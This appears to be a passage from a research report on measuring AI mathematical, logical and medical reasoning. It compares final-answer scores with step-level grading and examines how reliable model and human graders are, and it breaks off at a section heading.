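Checking a formal proof is the strictest form of step grading. The proof cannot skip a hard step by appealing to "standard arguments", and the checker rejects an incomplete proof even if an expert could fix it in a minute. Only a software bug could let a wrong proof through, and Epoch AI expects such cases to be exceedingly rare (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

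The checker cannot verify that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Lean's conventions sometimes differ from those of ordinary mathematics. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and it sets 3 − 5 equal to 0 because it has no negative value to return. The claim that (a − b) + b = a is therefore false for natural numbers in Lean when a = 3 and b = 5. A translator can also mistakenly include a condition that nothing satisfies, which makes any conclusion about the things that satisfy it trivially true. A model could give a valid proof of such a statement without proving anything about the original conjecture. A person has to check for wrong formal statements, which are like wrong answer keys.

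MathArena's third research benchmark, ArXivLean, has 41 statements from papers published in March and April 2026. A language model translated them into Lean, and a human expert checked the translations. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each proved seven (17.1%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro proved six. GPT-5.5 had answered 74% of the ArXivMath questions correctly, but bad reasoning behind those answers probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because in Lean the model must also prove any published result that the library lacks, sometimes in thousands of lines of code. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, an OpenAI model settled a conjecture of Erdős about unit distances with an 18-page proof, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive one deep theorem from first principles.

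Far larger formal proofs appeared within months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* describes OpenAI's release in October of a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in computer science, with a Lean version. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* reports that dozens of agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* describes a similar project, in which agents took 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages.

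These results are consistent with the 17%, which is the success rate on a fixed list of problems with one modest attempt at each. The famous proofs are successes that companies chose to publish, after much larger efforts and an unknown number of failures. For Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification, the agents also had human proofs to follow, so they had to formalise an argument rather than discover one.

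Given one attempt and $300 per problem, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra proved or disproved two (3%) of the 68 open Erdős problems described in the opening section, and four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000 across all attempts. Epoch AI records that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Low scores under a fixed budget were therefore a poor guide to what a company could achieve by spending more.

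Formalising old proofs also tests the standard that human referees apply. Axiom Math's agents found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments for the classification, which expert referees had accepted. First Proof's referees similarly passed solutions that needed small repairs.

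## How reliable the step graders are

The measured gap between final-answer scores and reasoning-step scores depends on the grader as well as on the model that wrote the solutions. Model judges are least reliable on solutions with a correct answer but flawed reasoning, which are the ones that create the gap.

### Flawed solutions with correct answers

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested how well nine models grade solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning. They took solved school and competition problems and, without changing the answer, removed a premise from the question, deleted an essential step, shuffled the steps, or had a model write a circular argument. The nine models graded the resulting 1,001 flawed solutions from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless work.

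The models could all do the mathematics. Each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions, and marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. But o1 marked down only 25% of the flawed solutions with correct answers, GPT-5 52%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79% and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, 83%. (Sun and colleagues gave 48% as the lowest score in their first version, for GPT-5.4, before they added o1 and other models.)

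Some of the flaws are debatable. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The spoiled solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then states that the stops are 25 miles apart without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the omission but gave full marks on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction "internally". Many teachers would do the same, although the grading instructions listed logical leaps as a fault. All nine models did poorly at detecting deleted steps, while most caught circular arguments, so the low scores partly reflect disagreement about what counts as a flaw.

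For comparison, 195 American adults solved and graded grade-school problems from the same collection. They solved 81% of the problems and caught 75% of the flawed solutions with correct answers. That is a difference of 6 points, compared with more than 40 for GPT-5. But they also marked down 17% of the sound solutions, more than any model did, so they may have caught some of the flawed ones by grading harshly in general. Fable 5 graded both kinds of solution more accurately than the participants did, even though its set included harder problems.

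Sun and colleagues then tested whether the correct answer itself influenced the verdict. They took flawed solutions that four open models had marked correct, and raised the final answer by one without changing the reasoning. Between 51% and 87% of the verdicts switched to "incorrect", depending on the model. In a second version, they kept the correct answer in the text but replaced the model's internal values at the answer with those recorded from the altered text. This switched 52% to 86% of the verdicts.

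A grader that judged the steps properly would have failed every version, so the experiment shows that many flawed solutions passed only because their answers were right. The models may not have checked the steps any better once the answer was wrong, because they could have failed those solutions for the altered answer alone.

Models trained to score steps have the same weakness. One from the Qwen family caught 94% of the solutions with wrong answers but 68% of the flawed solutions with correct answers. Sun and colleagues suspect that the training labels are the cause. Developers often label a step automatically by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. A strong model can fill in a missing step as it continues, so the incomplete solution gets a good label.

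### How the total can be right when many verdicts are wrong

Suppose a model gives 100 correct answers, of which 80 have sound reasoning. A grader passes 90% of the sound solutions and 35% of the flawed ones. It passes 72 sound solutions and 7 flawed ones, for a total of 79. This total is only 1 below the true count of 80, but 15 verdicts are wrong, because the grader rejects 8 sound solutions and accepts 7 flawed ones.

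The errors cancel only because of the mix of solutions. If p is the share of correct answers with sound reasoning, a is the share of sound solutions that the grader passes, and b is the share of flawed ones that it passes, then:

Reported share = pa + (1 − p)b

The table applies this to the same grader and to a stricter one that passes 75% of sound solutions and 10% of flawed ones.

| Sound solutions per 100 correct answers | First grader reports | Stricter grader reports |
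|---|---|---|
| 30 | 51.5 | 29.5 |
| 80 | 79.0 | 62.0 |
| 98 | 88.9 | 73.7 |

In the middle row, switching to the stricter grader raises the reported false-positive share from 21% to 38% for the same solutions. If the model answered every problem correctly, those figures are also the gap in points. The first grader scores the weak model too high and the strong one too low, so the measured difference between them is 37 points when the true difference is 68.

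Anyone who knows a and b can correct the reported share with the formula p = (reported share − b) ÷ (a − b). For the first grader's 79%, this gives (0.79 − 0.35) ÷ 0.55, or 80%. To estimate a and b, someone has to check a sample of the grader's verdicts on similar solutions.

Real judges show the same pattern. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,300 proofs by five models, covering 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Experts spent over 1,000 hours scoring the proofs from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass. Seven model judges scored the same proofs. In the table, the last column and the figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published rates.

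| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs rejected | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9%* | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2%* | 26% |

Comparing a judge's pass rate with the experts' is a poor way to validate the judge. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', and Gonzalez and colleagues describe it as the best aligned on that measure, but it was wrong about roughly one proof in five. GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer errors, even though its pass rate was further from the experts'.

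The judges' bias also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, the scores Llama 4 Maverick gave averaged 0.36 above the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's averaged 0.14 below, probably because it deducted points for omitting standard steps and the experts did not. If the gap between final-answer and step scores differs between two subjects, the judge's bias could therefore account for the whole difference.

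### Olympiad proofs with every step labelled

Expert labels on individual steps can show whether a judge rejects a proof for the right reason. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides expert labels for all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems. Experts spent an average of 90 minutes grading each solution, which then went through three rounds of review.

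The experts marked 58% of the steps correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. Part of the contrast comes from the marking rule, which counts any step that relies on an earlier error as wrong. A more forgiving rule would raise the share of correct steps, but Claude Sonnet 4 would still have only four fully correct solutions.

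Pandit and colleagues then had 29 models and step scorers label the same steps. A judge passes a solution if it marks every step correct. The published rates imply these counts:

| Judge | Sound solutions passed (of 42) | Flawed solutions passed (of 158) | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 10 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 15 | 49 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 37 | 32 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 65 | 106 |
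| GPT-4.1 | 41 | 126 | 167 |

With GPT-5 as the judge, the models would seem to have solved 46 problems soundly instead of 42. With GPT-4.1, they would seem to have solved 167. The weak judges recognise sound solutions well only because they pass nearly every solution.

A grader can correctly reject a solution but mark the wrong step as the first error. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the figures imply that the first step it marked wrong was the true first error in only 107 of them. Such mistakes don't affect V, which depends only on whether the solution fails, but they matter a great deal to anyone repairing the proof and to developers using the marks to train a model.

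Pandit and colleagues argue that verifying is easier than solving, because each of the three models usually labelled a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had got right when writing them. But a model could achieve this by grading only slightly better than a judge that marks every step correct. Such a judge would agree with the experts on exactly the steps that the model had got right, so its score for verifying would equal the model's score for solving.

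A judge's error rates also depend on which model wrote the solution. All three judges caught errors most easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught them least easily in Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Error rates measured on a weaker model's solutions could therefore make a judge look more reliable than it is at grading a stronger model's.

### Strict instructions and smaller judges

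Changing a judge's instructions can turn it from lenient to harsh. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* compares three sets of instructions on olympiad proofs that experts had graded. With the strictest set, which enforces step-by-step checking, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs. But that set lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on sound and flawed proofs, by 27%. If GPT-5.2 accepted almost no flawed proofs, it passed at most about half of the sound ones. In the example with 80 sound solutions out of 100, such a judge would give a false-positive share of at least 60% instead of 20%.

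Some instructions have much less effect. When Gonzalez and colleagues told GPT-5.2 Pro to penalise proofs that used advanced theorems without deriving them, the correlation between its scores and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67.

Smaller models come fairly close to the leading ones at judging proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* reports an average balanced accuracy of 77% for Qwen3.5-35B, the weakest model in the comparison, and 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest. The smaller models were less consistent when they judged the same proof three times, and they accepted flawed proofs more often. Sometimes they repeated the faulty argument as if it were their own check. Other times they supplied the missing justification and credited the proof with it, as DeepSeek-R1 did with Henry's bike trip.

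One remedy uses this habit by telling the judge to repair the proof, then mark it incorrect if the repair was more than trivial. Given 12 specialised instructions of this kind, an open model with 120 billion parameters found 137 of 140 known errors, counting an error as found if any one instruction exposed it. Used alone, some of these instructions made the model reject up to 37% of sound proofs. The researchers therefore combined 12 judgments, using both general and specialised instructions, and accepted a proof only if at least eight were favourable. On one test set, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, level with much larger models.

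Asking a grader the same question repeatedly is less effective than varying the instructions, because the grader tends to miss the same errors each time, whereas different instructions can expose different ones. Pandit and colleagues had a small open model vote on each step up to 16 times after brief reasoning, and its score barely improved. Letting the model reason at length in a single attempt raised its step-level score from 60 to 71 out of 100.

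### Marking schemes

Contest graders work from a marking scheme, which lists how many points each part of a proof earns. For one 2025 USAMO problem, the scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three further stages. It also caps the score at 5 out of 7 if the final lemma is flawed.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such a scheme helps a model judge. Its dataset, ProofBench (unrelated to the Vals AI test of the same name), has 435 proofs that three models wrote and experts scored from 0 to 7. The table shows how o3 performed as a judge when given different materials. A positive bias means that o3 gave higher scores than the experts did.

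| Material given to o3 | Average error (points) | Average bias (points) | Scores within 1 point of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | +0.92 | 49.5% |
| Also a reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 65.3% |
| Also a marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 72.8% |
| Also both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 76.5% |

Weaker judges improved even more with the marking scheme. DeepSeek-R1 overscored by 2.58 points on average without any extra material and by 0.42 with the scheme. Without a scheme, o3 was lenient mostly toward bad proofs. It overscored proofs worth 0 to 2 points by 1.7 points on average, apparently because it could not detect how little progress they contained.

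However, a judge can agree with experts who use the same scheme and still be wrong. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different marking scheme, its scores moved away from the experts', even when the same model had written both schemes from the same instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the original schemes, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. A poor scheme could have biased the experts and the judge in the same direction, making the judge look more accurate than it is.

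### Judges that grade their own model's work

A model acting as a judge may also favour its own proofs. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many on average but scored o3's almost correctly. DeepSeek-R1 overscored its own proofs by 0.99 points, while o3 underscored its own by 0.37.

This is weaker evidence of favouritism than it first appears, because DeepSeek-R1 overscored Gemini's proofs by nearly as much as its own, and o3 also overscored Gemini's. Gemini's proofs may look more correct than they are, which would fit the finding in *Hard2Verify* that Gemini's errors are hard to catch. After adjusting for proof quality and each judge's general strictness, Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no preference for proofs from the judge's own model family.

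A bias of a point or more out of 7 could still change a ranking. *Beyond Benchmarks* cites evidence that models can judge proofs very reliably, but warns that the judges' biases can distort comparisons between models. For this reason, the MathArena team used a jury and human review rather than a single judge for the 2026 USAMO.

### Disagreement between experts

All these tests use human grades as the standard, but human graders also disagree with each other. They agreed most closely on school exams with step-by-step marking schemes. For *RealMath-Eval* (2026), Mao, Xu and colleagues had a second person grade 50 student answers. The two graders gave the same score 82% of the time and never differed by 2 points or more. None of the four model judges matched the expert's score on more than 38% of the student answers. They did better on other models' solutions to the same problems, where Gemini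 3 Pro matched the expert's score 68% of the time. A test on student work can therefore understate how well a judge grades AI solutions.

On harder material, the experts who scored the proofs for Ma and colleagues were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, while o3 was within one point of the experts' final scores 76.5% of the time. The Open Proof Corpus judges agreed on 90% of their correct-or-incorrect verdicts, but the IMProofBench graders gave the same grade to a research-level proof only 56% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable because the scales differ, but graders seem to disagree more when there is no detailed marking scheme or few people know the subject well.

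Even rare mistakes by experts matter when a model is nearly always right. Suppose 98% of a model's correct answers have sound reasoning, and an expert misjudges 5% of solutions, sound or unsound. The expert would pass 93.2% of them, so the reported false-positive share would be about 7% instead of 2%, and most of the solutions the expert rejected would be sound. A single reading per solution is therefore too unreliable to measure the small gaps expected from the best current models on contest problems.

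## Logic and document questions

Some questions come with everything needed to answer them, such as a set of documents or a list of premises. A grader can check each step of a model's reasoning against that material. Researchers can also change one of the given facts and predict how the answer should change, which lets them test whether the written steps produce the answer.

### Steps that the text does not support

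*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) collects reasoning by ten models on four sets of questions. Two sets require the model to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The other two contain multiple-choice logic questions from graduate admission tests and civil service exams. A step counts as unfaithful if the given text neither states nor implies it, even if it is true. In one case, the text said that "almost all" advances in genetic research raise ethical dilemmas, and a model wrote that every advance does.

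Three open models first labelled every step, and all three gave the same label to 79% of them. Pham and colleagues wanted a difficult test set, so they chose solutions on which the models' labels differed. Two people labelled each step independently, and a more experienced annotator settled their disagreements. The test set has 437 solutions with 2,044 steps.

Of the test solutions with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. The rate was 51.6% for the Wikipedia questions and 47.3% for the logic questions. Each logic question had four options, so a guess would be right 25% of the time.

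The 49.5% is the share of flawed solutions that reached a correct answer, not the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning, so it corresponds to g in the simple model of the gap. Suppose that every solution without an unfaithful step is right. If half of all solutions contain such a step, about 33% of the correct answers are false positives, but if only a tenth do, the share is about 5%. The selection of the test set may have raised the 49.5% figure, because errors that divide the judges are probably subtler than most and may be less likely to make the answer wrong.

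### Remembered facts and corrected slips

Pham and colleagues describe two ways a flawed solution can reach the right answer. In one, the model fills a gap in its reasoning with a fact from its training. For example, Qwen3.5-27B had to name the main international airport in the city where a footballer's team is based. The passages named the club, IF Brommapojkarna. The model correctly added from memory that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, and gave the expected answer, Stockholm Arlanda. The passages come close to placing the club in Stockholm, because they call another club a "Stockholm rival".

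In the other, the model makes a mistake and then corrects it. Under the rule given in one logic question, it is fraud to sell an item you know to be defective while telling the buyer it is sound. Wilton sold a bicycle he knew very little about, said it was in good condition, and was accused of fraud when the brakes turned out to be defective. The task is to identify what is wrong with the accusation. Qwen3-8B first wrote that the case fits the definition of fraud. In its next step, it correctly distinguished knowing little about a bicycle from knowing that it is defective, and chose the right option.

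The second answer follows from a sound step rather than luck, and grading rules that allow self-corrected mistakes would pass the whole solution. The first is a false positive if the task is to reason from the text, but it is just as useful to a reader who only wants to find the airport. Pham and colleagues give one example of each route but do not count how often each occurs, so readers can't tell how much of the 49.5% comes from corrected mistakes.

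On a more ordinary sample, sound reasoning and correct answers went together more closely. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, had people label 1,080 answers by six models to questions about several documents. They report that correct answers came almost exclusively from solutions that used exactly the required documents and made no errors, but their figures suggest that this is too strong. On the easiest set, most models produced such solutions about 80% of the time but got nearly every answer right, so almost a fifth of their correct answers must have come from other solutions. Some of those solutions may have had only harmless flaws, since consulting one unnecessary document was enough to miss the standard. The gap between the rate of correct answers and the rate of such error-free solutions was largest for DeepSeek-R1 on MuSiQue, the hardest set.

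Rewarding correct answers does not reliably keep a model's steps faithful to the text. When Pham and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on answer rewards alone, its answer score on the Wikipedia questions rose from 17.7 to 39.1, but the share of its steps that a Qwen judge accepted fell from 68% to 64%. Adding a reward for faithful steps raised that share to 75% and the answer score to 40.1. The gain in the steps is less certain than the gain in the answers, because the step reward came from a model trained on labels by Qwen and Gemma judges, and judges from the same two families graded the steps.

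### Why one study found a growing gap and another a shrinking one

In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) checked reasoning steps against Freebase, a database of 126 million facts. Each fact links two things, as in "Justin Bieber is the child of Jeremy Bieber" and "Jeremy Bieber is the father of Jaxon Bieber". Together they show that Jaxon is Justin's brother. The models answered questions that required combining such facts, working from memory and writing one fact per step. A program matched each step to the most similar fact in Freebase. It accepted the reasoning if the matches were close enough and formed an unbroken path from the question to the correct answer.

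Across six models, the answer score exceeded the reasoning score by an average of 15.8 points on the Complex WebQuestions dataset and 16.4 on the GrailQA dataset. Both scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, so the difference only approximates A minus V. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the gap widens as models grow, and speculated that larger models know more answers without needing to reason.

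Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, reached the opposite conclusion with a benchmark called ProofGrid. In one of its tasks, a model reads a short proof in a simple logical notation and decides whether it is correct. Half of the 300 proofs are correct. The answer score counts only this verdict, while the full score also requires a model that rejects a proof to identify the first error, which a program checks. The difference between the two scores was small for the best models.

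The table shows results from both studies, with the gap, the false-positive share and g calculated from the two scores.

| Test | Model | Answer score | Score with steps | Gap (points) | False-positive share | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex WebQuestions | Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 25.2 | 11.3 | 31% | 0.15 |
| Complex WebQuestions | ChatGPT | 49.9 | 37.1 | 12.7 | 26% | 0.20 |
| GrailQA | Mistral 7B | 16.4 | 2.1 | 14.2 | 87% | 0.15 |
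| GrailQA | ChatGPT | 23.7 | 4.2 | 19.5 | 82% | 0.20 |
| ProofGrid | GPT-4o | 51 | 23 | 28 | 55% | 0.36 |
| ProofGrid | o3 | 92 | 82 | 10 | 11% | 0.56 |
| ProofGrid | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 94 | 3 | 3% | 0.50 |

The evidence for a widening gap is weaker than Nguyen and colleagues suggest. The gap grew with model size on GrailQA, but on Complex WebQuestions the mid-sized Vicuna 33B had the largest gap, at 28.6 points. ChatGPT, the largest model, had the lowest false-positive share on both sets. The program also rejected some sound reasoning. Two experts checked 100 of ChatGPT's responses to Complex WebQuestions and found that the program had accepted 84% of the valid paths, and that 95% of the paths it accepted were valid. Correcting for those rates would raise ChatGPT's reasoning score on that set to about 42 and shrink its gap from 13 points to about 8. The experts did not check GrailQA,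 where every model's reasoning score was below 5.

The two studies also measured different things. The Freebase questions test memory as well as reasoning, and a model can remember an answer without remembering the facts that lead to it. ProofGrid supplies all the premises and uses letters such as A and B instead of real people and places, so memory helps little. But its answers are much easier to guess. GPT-4o's 51% is about what random guessing would get, so its 28-point gap mostly reflects guessing. ProofGrid's step check is also less demanding, because a model that accepts a correct proof doesn't have to explain anything.

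The simple model of the gap is consistent with both results. On GrailQA, sound reasoning was so rare that the gap depended almost entirely on how often models found the answer some other way, and larger models did so more often. On ProofGrid, the best models failed the step check too rarely to have a large gap. Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute the shrinking gap to more honest reasoning and less reliance on superficial patterns, but acknowledge that scores near 100% leave little room for a gap.

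### Do the written steps produce the answer?

One objection to all of these measurements is that a model may work out the answer internally and write its steps as a separate report. Errors in the report would then be weak evidence about the model's ability, just as a person who explains a solution badly may still have solved the problem correctly.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes. They gave models chains of two to six facts about made-up names, so that the models could not answer from memory, and had them write down each intermediate result. They then changed one fact so that a step led to a different name, and recorded the model's internal values where it wrote that name. They copied those values into the original run at the same step. If the model uses the step, its answer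 should change to the one that follows from the altered name.

In Qwen3-4B, the answer changed as predicted in 77% of cases, compared with 11% when the researchers copied the values to a random position. Copying the values for the altered fact in the question itself worked 83% of the time, which is roughly the most this method could detect. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate was 55% overall, falling from 68% for chains of two facts to 30% for chains of six. All these runs had originally ended in a correct answer. The larger model therefore used most of what it wrote, but the smaller one often reached the answers to long problems some other way.

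A simpler test is to edit the written step and let the model continue. This changed Qwen3-4B's answer as predicted 88% of the time, probably because the model sometimes reacts to an edit in a step it would not otherwise have used. Editing can also make steps look less important than they are. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading finished reasoning mainly follows any answer stated in it. Damaging the earlier steps would then have little effect, even if the model had needed them to find the answer.

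The steps that affect a model's answer tend to come early in its reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off models' reasoning after each sentence and made them answer immediately. The problems covered mathematics, science and logic puzzles, and the researchers kept only cases in which reasoning had made a large difference. A model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, on average around the middle of the reasoning. Gemma 4 26B often settled on an answer after only 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

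Scalena and colleagues then altered some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs if the changes came before the jump and in 95% if they came after. When they altered half, the rates were 27% and 72%. So the later steps had some influence on the answer, although the researchers describe it as little or none.

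Late reasoning steps may matter more in logic problems than in others. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced certain late steps with text from other problems. Overall accuracy barely changed, but it fell by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a logic test whose steps depend closely on one another.

Errors in earlier steps are more likely than later ones to have affected the model's answer. A grader who gives every error the same weight will therefore count some correct answers as lucky when the error came after the model had settled on the answer.

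### Steps that do no work

In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) trained models whose steps contributed almost nothing to their answers. They fine-tuned copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One copy listed only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", and then gave the answer. Another also wrote the new equation after each operation, such as −4(2x + 13) = −132 and then 2x + 13 = 33. A third gave only the answer.

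| What the model writes | A | Correct answers with a wrong derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 56.4% | – |
| Operations, then answer | 58.7% | 16.6% |
| Operations and every new equation, then answer | 97.3% | None |

Listing the operations raised accuracy by only 2 points. The model that listed them had a gap of about 10 points between A and V, while the model that wrote every equation had no gap.

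The researchers then inserted random operations, such as "add 5 to both sides", into the models' work. A model that follows its own steps has to undo the change. The model that wrote every equation often failed to, and its accuracy fell below that of the operations-only model. But when it got the right answer, its derivation was wrong at most 3% of the time, compared with up to 35% for the operations-only model. The operations-only model stayed more accurate because its answers depended so little on what it had written.

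The operations-only model's accuracy fell rapidly as equations required more operations, while the other model's stayed mostly stable up to 12 operations, the most it had seen in training. Nadgir and colleagues found a similar pattern with questions about what characters in a story believe. A model that kept track of those beliefs got 87% right, compared with 44% for one that retold the story at similar length without tracking them. These were small models trained for narrow tasks, so the experiments show that steps can be decorative but don't establish how often they are in leading models.

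### When a faulty explanation matters

A model can reason correctly but explain a step wrongly. In ProofGrid's basic proof-writing task, DeepSeek-R1 correctly derived C from "A and C" but cited the rule for extracting the left half of the statement instead of the rule for the right half. Arkoudas and Batzoglou built a checker that repairs such errors. Only three models scored above 80% before the repairs, but several scored close to 100% after them. The checker still rejects invalid arguments, such as a proof in which GPT-5 treated A as established while trying to prove A.

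An explanation can also be better than the answer. GPT-4.1 once declared a correct proof wrong, but its description of the supposed error ended by concluding that the proof was correct. Models also make inferences in their own proofs that they reject when shown the same inferences in isolation. In such cases they seem to have learned the rule but apply it unreliably, which is still a failure for anyone who needs the proof.

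A tester can check whether a faulty explanation reflects a lack of ability by changing the problem so that a sound method would still work but the suspected shortcut would not. If a model may have relied on memory, the tester can change the facts. Had the passages placed the footballer's club in an invented city with its own airport, a model relying on memory would still have answered Stockholm Arlanda. If the model may be recognising a familiar pattern, the tester can make the problem longer, which is what exposed the operations-only model.

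A model that gives good explanations on short problems may still fail on longer ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro reliably found the first error in proofs that mostly had fewer than 50 steps, but Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that even the strongest models struggle to check more intricate proofs that run to hundreds of lines.

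## Medical diagnosis

Most medical benchmarks use multiple-choice questions with four or five options, so a blind guess is right 20–25% of the time, compared with 0.1% on the AIME. A model can therefore misread a scan or be wrong about how a drug works and still have a good chance of picking the correct option. Someone with medical training has to read the model's explanations to find such errors.

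### GPT-4 with vision on an image quiz

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this kind. It tested GPT-4 with vision, a 2023 OpenAI model that accepts images, on 207 five-option questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. The model had to write three separate sections, describing the image, recalling relevant medical knowledge and reasoning to an answer. Nine physicians from different specialties graded the responses, with one physician per question. They compared each section with the journal's official explanation and labelled it correct, partially correct or incorrect.

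The model chose the correct option for 81.6% of the questions. The physicians scored 77.8% from memory and 95.2% when they could look things up. But 35.5% of the model's correct choices (60 of 169) came with a flaw in at least one section, so V was 53% and the gap was 29 points.

| Section | Flawed, among correct choices | Agreement between two physicians (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | 27.2% | 0.47 |
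| Medical knowledge | 8.9% | 0.56 |
| Reasoning | 12.4% | 0.70 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Jin and colleagues calculated it from 34 internal medicine questions that a second physician also graded. The physicians agreed least about image descriptions, where they found most of the flaws.

Some of the flaws were minor. In one case, the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not realise that two skin lesions shown from different angles had the same cause. The grading guidelines reserved the label "incorrect" for reasoning that led to a wrong conclusion, so most of the flawed reasoning behind correct choices was presumably labelled "partially correct". A more lenient standard would give a smaller gap. But the physicians who answered more questions correctly themselves tended to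 find more flaws, which suggests that the others missed some.

In the simple model of the gap, these results put g, the chance that an unsound solution still reaches the right answer, at 0.61. That is about three times the rate for blind guessing among five options, so something besides blind guessing must have helped the AI model.

### Guessing with partial knowledge

Some of that help comes from the text of the question. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) removed the images from 743 questions from the same journal. GPT-5's score fell only from 80.9% to 67.6%, so it could often have described the image wrongly and still answered correctly. Clinicians agreed that 175 questions were impossible to answer without the image, but GPT-5 still got 37.7% of them right without it.

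The wrong options also contain clues. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four with irrelevant options from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image dropped to 20%, the rate for random guessing. The original options may have hinted at the kind of disease, or the model may have memorized them during training. With the image, the same change raised its score from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out.

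Models can do better than chance without seeing the question. In *PersianMedQA* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash saw only the four options and chose correctly 35.6% of the time. It scored highest, 46.8%, on medical ethics, where an option that mentions informed consent is more likely to be correct than one that withholds information from the patient.

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) withheld the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and the average score of 14 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Blind guessing explains little of this 31-point drop. If a model knows the answer to a share k of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 82.3% then means that k is 76.4%, so removing the lucky guesses would lower the score by only about 6 points. Most of the remaining drop must come from models no longer being able to recognise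 or eliminate options, or from the change in grading. Without options, for example, a question about the best next step may have several acceptable answers.

The drop was much smaller in *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026). On 162 case descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.7% with up to ten options and 88.9% without them. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.4% to 80.9%. Neither drop was statistically significant. Both models were larger than many of the 14, and clinicians accepted synonyms for the reference diagnosis. Multiple choice can therefore inflate a score a lot or hardly at all, depending on the model and the questions.

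### What counts as a step error

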